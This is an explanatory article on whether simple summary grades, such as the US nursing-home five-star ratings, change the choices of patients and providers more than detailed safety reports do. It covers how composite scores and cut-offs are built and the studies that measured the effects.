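# Do simple summary grades change behaviour where detailed safety reports do not?

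## What is a summary safety grade, and how could it change behaviour?

A summary safety grade is a single letter, colour, rank or star rating that shows how safe or good an organisation is overall. Governments and watchdogs publish these grades for restaurants, hospitals, schools and other services, either instead of or alongside a longer report that lists each finding separately. In December 2008, the US government added a grade to a website that had previously given families only separate measures of nursing-home quality.

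The website, Nursing Home Compare, belonged to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance for older people and people on low incomes. *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) describes how the site grew. It opened in 1998 with basic facts about each home and the violations inspectors had found. CMS added staffing levels in 2000 and clinical measures in 2002. By 2008 there were 19 clinical measures, including the shares of residents with pressure sores, in physical restraints, and in moderate to severe pain. Families could compare homes on only one measure at a time, and CMS did not try to rank the homes. In *Improving the Nursing Home Compare Web site*, a paper prepared for a public conference call in June 2008, CMS conceded that consumers could not easily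 get an overall sense of a home's quality from this information.

On 18 December CMS began rating homes from one star ("much below average") to five ("much above average"). CMS (2008) announced that about 12 per cent of the country's 15,800 homes had earned five stars and 22 per cent only one. The separate measures stayed on the site, but the stars appeared first and were far more prominent.

### Terms

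The pages of separate measures are a *detailed report*: a publication that gives many separate measures or findings without combining them into one verdict. The stars are a *summary grade*. A publisher often cuts such a grade from a *composite score*, the number that comes from combining several *component measures*, and has to choose *cut-offs*, the values of the score at which the grade changes. (CMS works in steps, starting from the inspection result and moving a home up or down for staffing and clinical measures.)

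The *provider* is the organisation being rated, which is a nursing home here but could be a hospital, restaurant, school or AI developer. The *user* is whoever chooses among providers, such as a patient, diner, parent, investor or business customer. Many users never open a report and depend on an *intermediary* to read ratings for them. For nursing homes this is often a hospital discharge planner, who arranges where a patient goes next. In a 2004 survey that Perraillon and colleagues cite, 28 per cent of discharge planners used Nursing Home Compare in their work.

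In AI, the usual detailed report is the *system card*, which a developer publishes about a model. It typically describes each test and what the developer did about the risks found. It does not normally give a single safety grade.

### From publication to safer provision

Florence Nightingale, who published hospital mortality rates in the nineteenth century, used to remind herself that "reports are not self executive". Bevan and Hamblin (2009) repeat this in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* when explaining how publishing performance figures might improve performance. Somebody has to read the figures and act on them, and who that is depends on how publication is expected to bring about the improvement.

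The most familiar way for published safety information to work is through users, who compare providers and choose the better ones. More people then end up with safe providers, even if no provider changes anything. Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, called this selection. It requires the user, or an intermediary, to find the report before choosing, work out whether a high or low score is better on each measure, and agree that the measure matters. Users may not agree, for reasons the publisher does not expect. *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use* describes a scheme that posted prescribing figures on bulletin boards and in brochures to reduce the overuse of injections, which can spread infection, but a patient who likes injections will not take a high injection rate as a warning.

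Providers may also improve in order to keep their users. For this to happen, a manager has to recognise the home's weak spots in the report and believe that users will leave over them. The manager's belief matters more than whether users really would leave. In *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, Pimentel, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe a 2004 survey in which 80 per cent of nursing-home administrators had viewed their first report card. But 40 per cent were ambivalent about whether the measures were valid, and what administrators did next depended on that judgement. Professionals may also fix a fault simply because someone has shown it to them, even if the public never sees the report, but Bevan and Hamblin report evidence that this is a rather weak stimulus.

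Reputation is a separate motive, because a manager can dread a bad mark in the local paper without expecting to lose a single customer. The people who must understand the report are then the wider public, including neighbours, journalists and staff, most of whom are not choosing a provider at all. Bevan and Hamblin take from the health researcher Judith Hibbard four conditions for a reporting system to have an effect:

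- it ranks providers;
- its publisher spreads it widely;
- the public can easily see who is doing well and who badly;
- later reports follow, showing whether performance has improved.

A star rating almost automatically meets the conditions of ranking and clarity. Wide circulation and follow-up depend on the publisher's effort and budget, so a detailed report could also be widely circulated and followed up.

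Finally, regulators, payers or insurers can attach consequences to a grade. The English health service gave its hospital trusts zero to three stars from 2001. Chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs, while three-star trusts won more freedom from central control. These consequences could work even if nobody outside the health ministry read the ratings. The official or insurer has to understand whether the measure is sound enough to justify a penalty that the provider will contest. They are paid to read and have time for a long document, so simplification probably matters less to them than to a family with a few days to find a bed, though a single cut-off is easier to write into a rule or a contract.

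### Why one grade might do more than many measures, or less

The case for a summary grade starts with people's limited attention. Perraillon and colleagues cite psychology experiments suggesting that people may give information more weight in a decision when they have less of it. Someone comparing five nursing homes on 19 measures has 95 numbers to look at. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues point out in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star* (2020) that quality measures often do not correlate with one another. A home may do well on pain and badly on pressure sores, and the user has to decide how much each matters. With a composite grade, the measures are already weighted, so the user can compare homes at a glance.

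A summary grade, however, weights the measures by somebody else's priorities. Mukamel and colleagues asked residents and their relatives how much extra travel they would accept for specific improvements in care, and turned the answers into weights. They then rated 10,676 nursing homes on the same seven measures twice, once with these weights and once by the CMS method. They say the two ratings matched about half the time, though the matching cells in their table for the overall rating add up to roughly 42 per cent of homes. Relying on intermediaries does not solve the problem, because their priorities differ too. In *The elicitation of patient and physician preferences for calculating consumer-based composite measures* (2023), Emmert, Rohrbacher and colleagues asked German patients and referring doctors to choose between imaginary hospitals for a hip replacement. Patients gave most weight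 to complications after surgery, while doctors gave most weight to how often a hospital had to operate again within a year.

A summary grade leaves out some detail. Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, found that routine inspections and complaint investigations provide different information about a nursing home, yet CMS merges them into one inspection star rating. Readers can still look up the separate results, but most visitors to report cards with summary ratings stop at the summary page, according to earlier research cited by Perraillon and colleagues.

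Distrust is another obstacle. Just before the launch, HealthDay's *Government Launches Nursing Home Rating System* quoted one association of care providers as calling the stars "a great idea prematurely implemented". The association's members had an obvious interest in criticising the ratings, but there was a real weakness in them, because the homes supplied their own staffing figures and clinical data and CMS did little to verify either. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care*, a study from January 2026, still calls the five-star system an unreliable measure of performance.

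A user may understand and believe the grade but have nowhere better to go. In Perraillon and colleagues' data, 31 per cent of five-star homes were more than 95 per cent full when the ratings came out, against 17 per cent of one-star homes, so the homes people would most want were the least likely to have a free bed. Families also want a home nearby, and residents on Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes, need one with a bed for Medicaid patients. CMS's launch-day questions and answers, *Improving the Nursing Home Compare Web site* (2008), advises families in areas with only one-star or two-star homes not to rely on the rating alone and to use it as a starting point for talking to the home. This is sensible advice, but families who follow it are no longer using the grade to select a home. Five years before the star ratings, Berwick and colleagues had argued more generally that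 the lack of simple and reliable measures was only part of the problem, because the people expected to act on them often lacked the capacity to do so.

### Four changes that arrive together

Four things tend to change at once when a grade is introduced, so a later rise in admissions to good homes may not be due to the grade's simplicity. The *format* changes from many measures to one mark. The *content* may change if the publisher collects or calculates something new. *Visibility* usually increases because a launch brings press coverage and a redesigned page. There may also be new *consequences*, such as bonuses, penalties or inspections that depend on the grade.

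The nursing-home stars are a fairly mild case, but even they combined several of these changes. CMS meant to leave the underlying content alone, but it adjusted the staffing figures for how much care each home's residents needed, where the old site had shown raw hours, and it based the clinical part of the rating on only 10 of the 19 measures. It also made the information more visible by issuing a new brochure, rearranging the pages, and adding maps and better tools for searching and sorting. The agency was also planning a trial of paying homes according to quality, and had done much of the work for the stars while preparing that trial. A manager who saw the stars in 2008 might well have guessed that payments tied to quality would follow. The English hospital stars are at the other extreme, since they combined a new ranking with national press coverage and threats to people's jobs.

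The *format effect* is the change in behaviour that comes from presenting the same information more simply. Only a study that holds content, visibility and consequences fixed can isolate it. An experiment could do this by showing half the participants a table of measures and the other half the same table with a star rating computed from it, on otherwise identical pages. Real policies seldom change the format alone, so reviewers have to be strict about which studies they include. For example, Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, excluded every study that could not separate the effect of publication from the effect of performance pay.

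### Two study designs

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers mostly use two designs. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that did not. Suppose a province starts giving its swimming pools letter grades while its neighbour goes on publishing full inspection reports. Serious hygiene violations fall from 20 to 12 per hundred inspections in the province with grades, a drop of 8, and from 18 to 15 in the neighbour, a drop of 3. The estimated effect of the policy is the difference, 8 − 3 = 5 violations per hundred inspections. This is right only if violations in the first province would also have fallen by 3 without the grades. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two places were moving in parallel beforehand. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else the province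 changed at the same time, such as hiring twice as many inspectors. Bevan and Hamblin reason along similar lines about ambulances. The countries of the United Kingdom had a common target for reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England made it part of the star ratings. Any gap that opened up between England and the others reflects the combined effect of the stars, the publicity and the job threats.

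*Regression discontinuity* compares providers just above a cut-off with providers just below it. Suppose an inspectorate scores nurseries out of 100 and gives an A to those scoring 80 or more. Nurseries that scored 78 or 79 enrol an average of 40 new children the following year, and those that scored 80 or 81 enrol 44. A point or two of difference in quality can hardly explain that gap, so the A itself probably attracted most of the four extra children. This reasoning fails if nurseries can raise their own scores just over the cut-off, because those that do may differ in other ways. Perraillon and colleagues used this design on the first nursing-home stars and could largely rule this out, because CMS had not published its formula in advance, a home's inspection stars depended on how every other home in its state had done, and no home could change its inspection result before the next visit.

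They found that an extra star brought extra admissions at most of the cut-offs, and they read this as a response to the stars beyond any response to the measures that had been public for years. That seems fair, since homes just either side of a cut-off had similar published measures and the same publicity. But the design measures only the effect of one more star where stars already exist, for homes close to a cut-off, and not the effect of moving from a detailed report to a grade. The estimate also includes any consequence that begins exactly at the cut-off, such as an insurer dropping every home below three stars. A jump in admissions does not mean that residents are safer, because the homes being compared are, by design, nearly the same.

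## How are many measures turned into one grade?

The cut-offs that these studies exploit come at the end of a long calculation. A publisher chooses the measures, puts them on one scale, weights them, combines them into a composite score and decides where one grade stops and the next begins. Sensible people could make each of these choices differently, and publishers do not always explain theirs. McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues (2026), in *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, reviewed 325 publications that built composite scores for health care. Only 52 gave a full account of how they dealt with missing data. Only 64 did so for uncertainty, meaning how far the scores would change through chance or under other methods. (The reviewers assumed that a team had skipped any step it did not describe, so actual practice may be somewhat better.)

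### Choosing measures and putting them on one scale

CMS picked 10 clinical measures for the first nursing-home stars, seven for long-stay residents and three for short-stay residents. CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2008) lists the criteria, which included validity, reliability, importance and how far a home could control the result. Some homes had too few residents for a usable figure on every measure. If a home had data on at least four of the seven long-stay measures, CMS filled the gaps with the state average, which usually earned the middle number of points. About 5 per cent of homes had at least one gap filled, so their stars partly reflected care in other homes.

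Measures come in different units, such as minutes, percentages and hours of nursing, and the publisher has to convert them before adding them up. One common conversion is the z-score:

z = (provider's result − average result) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around the average. CMS uses z-scores in its separate star ratings for hospitals. In 2021 those ratings drew on 49 measures, including the typical time patients spend in the emergency department, which averaged 151 minutes across hospitals with a standard deviation of 46. A hospital at 151 minutes scores 0, and a hospital at 197 minutes is one standard deviation worse than average.

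Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, object that such a score does not show whether the difference matters to patients. They built an alternative scale that gives 100 to any time under 120 minutes and close to 0 to any time over 600. A hospital with a time of 151 minutes scores 99 out of 100 on this scale, but is rated average by the original method.

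Min-max scaling sets the worst result at 0 and the best at 100:

score = 100 × (provider's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

Suppose the fastest hospital takes 90 minutes and the slowest 600. A hospital at 151 minutes then scores 88. If a new hospital joins with a time of 1,110 minutes, the score of the hospital at 151 minutes rises to 94, even though its own time hasn't changed. A publisher can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance.

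For the clinical measures in nursing homes, CMS sorted homes into fifths. On most measures the best fifth earned 12 points and the others 9, 6, 3 and 0. Small differences therefore matter a lot where homes have similar results. On the 2008 figures, a home that physically restrained 1 per cent of its long-stay residents earned 9 points, while one that restrained 2 per cent earned 6. But the share of short-stay patients in moderate to severe pain could rise from 9 to 14 per cent without the home losing any points.

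A publisher who adds up raw figures is also choosing weights, perhaps without meaning to. CMS calculates its inspection score by adding the penalty points from routine inspections to those from complaint investigations. In Peterson and Bowblis's data, the standard deviation was 45.6 points for routine inspections and 3.4 for complaints, so routine inspections largely decided how homes ranked. When the two researchers rated homes on each source separately, only 31 per cent earned the same number of stars on both. CMS may be content with this, since a fault of a given seriousness carries the same number of points whoever reports it. But a home that draws many complaints can still have a respectable inspection rating.

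### Weights

In the clinical part of the nursing-home stars, CMS gave two measures up to 20 points each instead of 12 because they matter so much to residents. These measures recorded how many residents were becoming less able to look after themselves or move about. For hospitals in 2021, CMS gave 22 per cent of the weight each to mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 12 per cent to timely and effective care.

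The weights cannot be calculated from the data alone, so somebody has to judge which measures matter most. Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023), in *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?*, asked 1,025 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, to choose between imaginary hospitals. On average, they would pay $1,698 more for an extra star on clinical outcomes and $615 for an extra star on safety. These categories come from a different Medicare scheme, so the amounts do not translate directly into weights for the hospital stars. Still, they give little support for counting safety and mortality equally.

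The value of a star also depended on the starting point, a pattern that no fixed weight can reproduce. Going from four to five stars on clinical outcomes was worth about $300, while the lower steps were worth about $1,800 each on average.

### Three ways of combining scores

Suppose two care homes have equally weighted scores out of 100 for fire safety, medicines and infection control. Home X scores 90, 90 and 30, and Home Y scores 70 on all three.

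| Rule | Formula for n scores | Provider X | Provider Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | about 62 | 70 |
| Minimum | smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | 30 | 70 |

With the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain on any hazard offsets a one-point loss on any other, however bad that other score already is. This is reasonable if every point represents the same expected harm. In that case, X's residents suffer more infections but fewer fires and medication errors, and the total harm is the same as at Y. Few safety scores are scaled this way, and converting them to z-scores or fifths does not fix that.

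The geometric mean depends on percentage changes, so a one-point change matters more where the score is low. If X fell from 30 to 29 on infection control, it would have to raise one of its scores of 90 to about 93 to compensate. To match Y's overall score, X would need 42 on infection control. A zero on any hazard makes the whole score zero.

Under the minimum rule, a good score on one hazard cannot make up for a bad score on another. X could raise both its 90s to 100 and would still score 30. This suits hazards where one failure can be catastrophic, such as a locked fire exit. But a home scoring 30 on all three hazards gets the same result as X, although it is more dangerous. The rule is also sensitive to measurement error. If a home is sound on ten hazards, but each measurement has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly low, the chance that at least one is wrongly low is 1 −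 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

McDonnell and colleagues found additive, multiplicative and "non-compensatory" methods of combining measures in health care. In a non-compensatory method, a good score cannot make up for a bad one.

### Where one grade ends

A publisher can set cut-offs relative to other providers or at a fixed level. CMS chose relative cut-offs for its inspection stars. In each state, the best 10 per cent of homes got five stars, the worst 20 per cent got one, and the rest were split equally among two, three and four. CMS ranked homes within states because states inspect differently. Under the first published cut-offs, a home with 35 penalty points earned five stars in Arkansas and one star in North Dakota. Tougher inspectors in Arkansas may explain some of that gap. But CMS acknowledged that states' Medicaid policies affect both the quality of care and enforcement, so ranking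 within states probably hides some real differences in quality between states.

CMS also redrew the inspection cut-offs every month, so a home could gain or lose a star because of inspections elsewhere in the state. Relative cut-offs cannot show general progress, because even if every home became safer, a fifth of them would still have one star.

CMS used fixed levels for the top staffing rating. A home needed 4.08 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses. Because the levels were fixed, a manager could work out exactly how many more hours would earn the fifth star.

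The problem with fixed cut-offs is that the share of homes with the top grade grows. In 2008 CMS set the cut-offs for clinical quality so that 10 per cent of homes would get five stars, and planned to keep them for two years. In the ratings for late 2017, 48 per cent of homes got five stars, according to Mukamel and colleagues, though CMS had also changed the measures by then.

For hospitals, CMS uses k-means clustering, according to RISE Health's *CMS drops 2026 OPPS Proposed Rule*. This statistical procedure sorts hospitals into five groups so that the scores within each group are close together, and the cut-offs fall where one group meets the next.

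### The nursing-home stars, step by step

In the 2008 scheme each fault that inspectors found carried penalty points. An isolated fault that had actually harmed someone cost 20, and a widespread one that put residents in immediate jeopardy cost 150 or more. The latest inspection counted for half of the score, the one before for a third and the one before that for a sixth. A home with 60, 30 and 30 points, starting with the latest, therefore scored 30 + 10 + 5 = 45, before any extra points for failing to correct faults. CMS turned this score into inspection stars and then worked out the overall rating as follows:

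1. Start with the inspection stars.
2. Add a star if the home has four or five stars for staffing and this is more than its inspection stars. Take one away if it has only one star for staffing.
3. Add a star if the home has five stars for clinical quality. Take one away if it has only one.
4. If the home has only one inspection star, do not let it gain more than one star in total.
5. If the home is in the Special Focus programme, for homes with a long record of serious problems, do not let it have more than three stars.

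The result could never go below one star or above five.

A home with three stars for inspections, four for staffing and five for clinical quality starts at three, gains one star for staffing and another for clinical quality, and ends at five. A home with four stars for inspections and three for each of the others starts at four and stays there. The home with the poorer inspection record gets the higher overall grade, even though CMS wanted inspections to dominate because, as Perraillon and colleagues explain, independent inspectors carry them out.

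Some improvements did not raise a home's overall rating. A home with three stars for inspections, four for staffing and three for clinical quality got four stars overall, including a bonus star for staffing. If it earned a fourth inspection star, it lost the bonus, because its staffing rating was no longer higher than its inspection rating, and it stayed at four overall. CMS designed the rule to stop homes with four stars for both inspections and staffing from reaching five overall on those ratings alone.

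The limit in step 4 works more like a minimum rule. A home with one star for inspections and five stars for everything else ends at two, whereas a plain average would be 3.7. CMS reasoned that two ratings based on homes' own figures should not outweigh a visit by trained inspectors who had found very serious problems. The Special Focus limit was for homes that repeatedly improved and then slipped back, since the other ratings relied heavily on recent results.

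CMS has since changed much of this. Since July 2022, a home has needed five stars for staffing to gain the extra star, according to CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023). The home with three, four and five stars now gets four overall, the same as the home with four, three and three. The staffing rating combines six measures, including weekend staffing and staff turnover, and uses payroll data. The clinical rating uses 15 measures. Since January 2026, the measure of antipsychotic drug use has supplemented what homes report with insurance claims, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* by the nursing-home association AHCA/NCAL.

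In 2025 CMS stopped counting the oldest of the three routine inspections, a change it announced in *QSO-25-20-NH* (2025). The latest inspection and the past year's complaints now make up 75 per cent of the inspection score, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. A bad inspection therefore hurts a home's rating more than before, but it also stops counting sooner. The inspection stars still depend on a home's rank within its state.

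CMS now periodically raises the cut-offs for clinical quality grades by half of the average improvement in homes' scores, to prevent too many homes from getting the top grade. It did so in July 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. If scores have gone up by 10 points on average, the cut-offs go up by 5. Homes that improve by more than the cut-offs rise can still gain stars, but a home can lose a star even if its performance has not declined, as Plante Moran's *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warned managers.

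### How much the method matters

Barclay and colleagues recalculated the 2021 star ratings of 3,339 hospitals from the same data, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Change to the method | Hospitals whose stars changed | Average change in rank, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0–100 scales instead of z-scores | 55.4% | 15.4 |
| Measures regrouped by how closely they correlate | 31.9% | 6.6 |
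| Equal weight for each of the five groups of measures | 24.5% | 2.6 |

Equal weights hardly changed the order of the hospitals, but a quarter received a different number of stars. Almost all of these hospitals moved up, and the share with one star fell from 9.6 to 6.6 per cent. Since the order stayed nearly the same, most of the changes probably came from small shifts in the clustering procedure's boundaries between ratings.

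Barclay and colleagues then varied all three choices together in 10,000 simulations. On average, 52 per cent of hospitals received a different rating from the official one, and 39 per cent of five-star hospitals lost their fifth star. Large changes were much less common, and 79 per cent of hospitals with four or five stars still had four or five. The 52 per cent depends on which alternatives the researchers considered reasonable, so it is not an error rate. The fixed scales, in particular, measure whether care is good, while z-scores measure whether it is better than average. A user who sees only the stars does not know which of these they represent.

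The choice of weights has a similar effect on nursing home ratings. When Mukamel and colleagues used the weights of residents and relatives, the ratings of about 41 per cent of homes changed by one star and those of roughly one in six changed by two or more. Relatives made up 90 per cent of the people surveyed, so residents alone might have produced a different ranking. In earlier work by Mukamel's team, the choices of people who built a personal composite matched those based on the official stars only a third of the time.

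A home's star rating can change when CMS revises its method, even if the overall distribution of points stays the same. In 2024 CMS introduced a new way of adjusting staffing figures for residents' needs, and reset the cut-offs to keep that distribution the same. It told homes in *QSO-24-14-NH* that their individual staffing ratings might still change because of the new adjustment.

### Chance near a cut-off

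Even if everyone accepted the grading method, some providers would get the wrong grade by chance. A home may have an unusually bad winter, or inspectors may visit on a good day. Suppose the cut-off for an A is 80 and random error in the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A home whose true level is 81 will miss its A about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a home whose true level is 86.

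This is worse when a home has few patient assessments. In 2008 CMS counted a short-stay measure if a home had at least 20. With 20 assessments, one case of delirium gave a rate of 5 per cent and earned 3 points out of 12, while no cases earned at least 9. If the home had usable data only for short-stay patients, CMS multiplied its points by 136/36 to put it on the same scale as other homes. A six-point difference, from 9 to 3, then became about 23 points, enough to take a home from four stars for clinical quality to two. CMS pooled data from three quarters of a year to reduce such swings.

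A family comparing two homes on either side of a cut-off therefore learns almost nothing from the extra star. Barclay and colleagues advise against assuming that a one-star difference between hospitals means anything, though a difference between the top two grades and the bottom two may well be real.

Some providers will get the wrong grade however many grades there are. With only pass and fail, fewer providers are near a cut-off, but a mistake can turn a pass into a fail. More providers are misgraded on a ten-grade scale, though most of them are only one grade off. A publisher can help readers see which cases are close by printing the composite score and its margin of error next to the grade.

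### Limiting the stars of hospitals weak on safety

Because the hospital score is a weighted average, a hospital could be among the worst in the country on safety and still earn five stars by doing well on everything else. In November 2025, CMS announced that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars, and that in later years they would automatically lose a star (CMS, 2025). The limit applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). CMS applies it after the clustering procedure has assigned the stars.

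A maximum of four stars is still generous for a hospital with very poor safety results, and the limit will affect few hospitals. On 2024 data, it would have lowered the rating of 14 hospitals out of 2,847, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. The automatic loss of a star, due to replace the limit in 2027 or later, would have affected 459 hospitals, or about 16 per cent.

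Neither version is a true minimum rule. The deduction is one star whether a hospital is just inside the lowest quarter for safety or the worst in the country. Because the cut-off is relative, some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, including some that are there by chance. Good scores can also offset bad ones within the safety group. In 2021 the group had eight measures, including complications after hip and knee surgery and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. Barclay and colleagues suspect that some of these measures are unrelated to one another. A hospital with many infections could stay out of the lowest quarter, and so keep its fifth star, because its hip and knee operations went well.

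## Do patients choose differently when they see stars?

The introduction of star ratings for American nursing homes was close to a test of whether format affects choice. Families had the separate clinical measures for six years before CMS added the stars, and the measures stayed on the website afterwards. If people ignored the measures but followed the stars, the simpler format is a plausible reason, but so is the publicity around the launch.

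### Six years of separate measures

CMS first published clinical measures in April 2002, for homes in six pilot states, and extended them to the whole country that November. Konetzka (2012) counts ten measures in this first set, six for people with chronic conditions and four for *post-acute* patients, who stay briefly to recover after hospital. Medicare pays for most post-acute stays, while Medicaid and residents themselves pay for most long ones.

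The pilot states started early, so researchers briefly had a control group. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, compared the pilot states with the others and found that publication generally made no difference to demand for nursing homes. Their data ran from 1999 to 2005, but the other states caught up within seven months, so the comparison could only detect a fairly quick response.

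*Do consumers respond to publicly reported quality information?* (2012), by Rachel Werner and colleagues, looked only at post-acute care, from 2000 to 2003. Once the scores were public, patients were more likely to go to homes with better ones. The link was statistically significant but small, and the researchers concluded that there was "minimal consumer response". The two studies are compatible, since a small shift among short-stay patients could easily go undetected in figures for all residents.

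Perraillon and colleagues suggest that people either did not know about the website or did not understand what they found there. A simpler page helps people who opened the site and gave up, but not people who have never heard of it.

### What changed after December 2008

In 2007 Senator Ron Wyden asked at a congressional hearing why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. CMS designed the stars after that hearing, according to Brookings (2016).

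Werner, Konetzka and Daniel Polsky then studied whether patients had chosen homes with more stars. Penn LDI's *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016), a research brief from the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their work. They had records of 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 homes between 2005 and 2010. About 92 per cent of these patients were post-acute, so the results offer little evidence about people choosing a permanent home.

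Good homes may have attracted more patients even before the stars, through word of mouth or doctors' recommendations. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how many stars each home would have had in the years before CMS published any. They measured how strongly patients favoured homes with more stars in those years, then checked whether the preference grew once the stars were public. They also accounted for distance, free beds and features that people might treat as signs of quality.

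The preference did grow. One-star homes lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4 per cent, while homes in between changed little. These changes are relative, so a one-star home with 10 per cent of local admissions would fall to 9.2 per cent, and a five-star home with the same share would rise to about 10.6 per cent. The trade magazine article Provider's *Studies* points out that the figures come from a simulated market. They are the researchers' predictions for a typical area, based on their model of patient choice.

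The timing fits, since the share of patients going to four-star and five-star homes began to rise in early 2009. But CMS introduced the stars in every state at once, so there was no state without them for comparison. If something else had started steering patients towards better homes that winter, its effect would have been counted as an effect of the stars. For example, more families were probably looking things up online by then.

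Penn LDI claims that the study isolated the effect of moving to a summary measure, because the detailed data were available both before and after the change. New content is an unlikely explanation, since CMS changed the content only slightly, but publicity is still a possible one. The separate measures might also have attracted more users if CMS had promoted them as heavily as the stars.

Konetzka warned in Provider that a nursing home's star rating combines the quality of its post-acute and long-term care. Someone who uses the stars to choose a home for three weeks of physiotherapy is therefore judging it partly on how well it looks after people who live there for years.

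### The effect of one more star

The regression discontinuity study by Perraillon and colleagues deals with the publicity problem, because homes just above and just below a cut-off went through the same launch. The researchers compared admissions in the first halves of 2008 and 2009. Their main analysis used homes within three percentile points of a cut-off in their state's ranking of inspection scores. They also kept only homes whose overall rating equalled their inspection rating, about 60 per cent of the total, because the inspection score alone determined how many stars these homes received.

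In simplified form, their model is:

ln(admissions) = b₀ + b₁ × (extra star) + b₂ × (year) + other factors

"Extra star" is 1 for a home on the higher side of the cut-off after the ratings are published, and 0 otherwise. The other factors include the home's exact distance from the cut-off, its size and its mix of residents. Because the model uses the logarithm of admissions, e^b₁ is the ratio of admissions with the extra star to admissions without it. For four stars against three, b₁ was 0.046, and e^0.046 is about 1.047, or 4.7 per cent more admissions.

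Three stars instead of two brought 3.6 per cent more admissions. Five instead of four brought 2.1 per cent more, but the evidence for this is weaker, significant only at the 90 per cent level. Two stars instead of one made no detectable difference.

For a home that admits 180 people a year, an increase of 5 per cent means nine more. The increase is modest, but homes on either side of a cut-off had nearly the same inspection record, so these nine people were responding to a very small difference. The estimate covers only the first six months and a gap of one star. A gap of two or three stars would probably influence more people.

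The effects were larger where people could act on the ratings. Among homes less than 95 per cent full, the gains were 7.1 per cent for three stars against two, 4.9 per cent for four against three and 4.5 per cent for five against four. The effect of a fourth star also depended on competition. The researchers estimated that it raised admissions by about 6 per cent in counties with more competition than a market of four equally large homes would have, and had no effect in other counties.

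The table shows how far these numbers depend on the choice of three percentile points. It converts the researchers' estimates for different bands into percentage changes in admissions. A narrower band compares more similar homes but includes fewer of them. An asterisk marks results significant at the 95 per cent level.

| Percentile points either side of the cut-off | 2 stars v 1 | 3 stars v 2 | 4 stars v 3 | 5 stars v 4 |
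|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 7.7* | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 6.2* | 8.2* | −1.6 |
| 3 (main analysis) | −0.7 | 3.6* | 4.7* | 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 5.3* | 2.3* |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.4* | 2.3* |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The gains in the middle of the scale disappear when the band is widened to six points, which is a little worrying. If there is a real jump at the cut-off and the model fits the trend around it properly, a wider band should give a more precise estimate of the same jump. The model may fit badly over the wider range, where homes differ more from one another. Or chance may have inflated the estimates from the narrow bands, the narrowest of which had only 131 homes around the cut-off between two and three stars.

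When the researchers included all homes, the gains fell to between 1 and 2 per cent, and none was significant at the 95 per cent level. This analysis is less reliable because four-star and five-star homes already differed in several ways before the ratings came out.

An early version of the study, the conference abstract *Evaluating the Effects of Five-star Composite Ratings of Nursing Homes* (Perraillon, 2014), also reported a different pattern. Its largest gains were for five stars over four and for two over one. In the published 2019 paper, the gain for five over four is the smallest, and the gain for two over one has disappeared. In both versions an extra star attracts patients, which seems likely to be right for the upper part of the scale. The exact percentages, and where on the scale the effect is largest, are much less certain.

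The two studies also conflict somewhat. If one-star homes lost 8 per cent of their market share while two-star homes barely changed, a gap should have appeared at the cut-off between them, but Perraillon and colleagues found none. Patients may have taken longer than six months to turn away from one-star homes, which Werner, Konetzka and Polsky could have detected because their data continue to 2010. Or the losses may have fallen mainly on the very worst homes, far below the cut-off. In that case the overall star rating can't fully explain them, because every one-star home had the same rating.

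### Why the worst homes did not lose out to slightly better ones

A safety rating should mainly help people avoid dangerous providers, so the lack of an effect for the lowest-rated providers matters more than the small effect for the highest-rated ones. Perraillon and colleagues offer several explanations.

Medicaid paid for about two-thirds of residents in one-star homes, compared with 55 per cent in five-star homes. People on Medicaid tend to have less education and may be less likely to look up ratings online. The researchers recognise that these people could also respond more to stars, since a simple rating should be especially useful to someone who would struggle with a table of percentages, though they would still have to see it.

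Families may also think that a two-star home is hardly better than a one-star home. If both look bad, it is reasonable to pick the one closer to relatives who will visit.

A shortage of beds could be a third reason, but two-star homes cannot simply have been full. Among homes with room to spare, two-star homes had 3.1 per cent fewer admissions than one-star homes. A shortage of beds for Medicaid patients in particular could still have played a part, because a home with an empty bed may prefer to keep it for someone who pays more.

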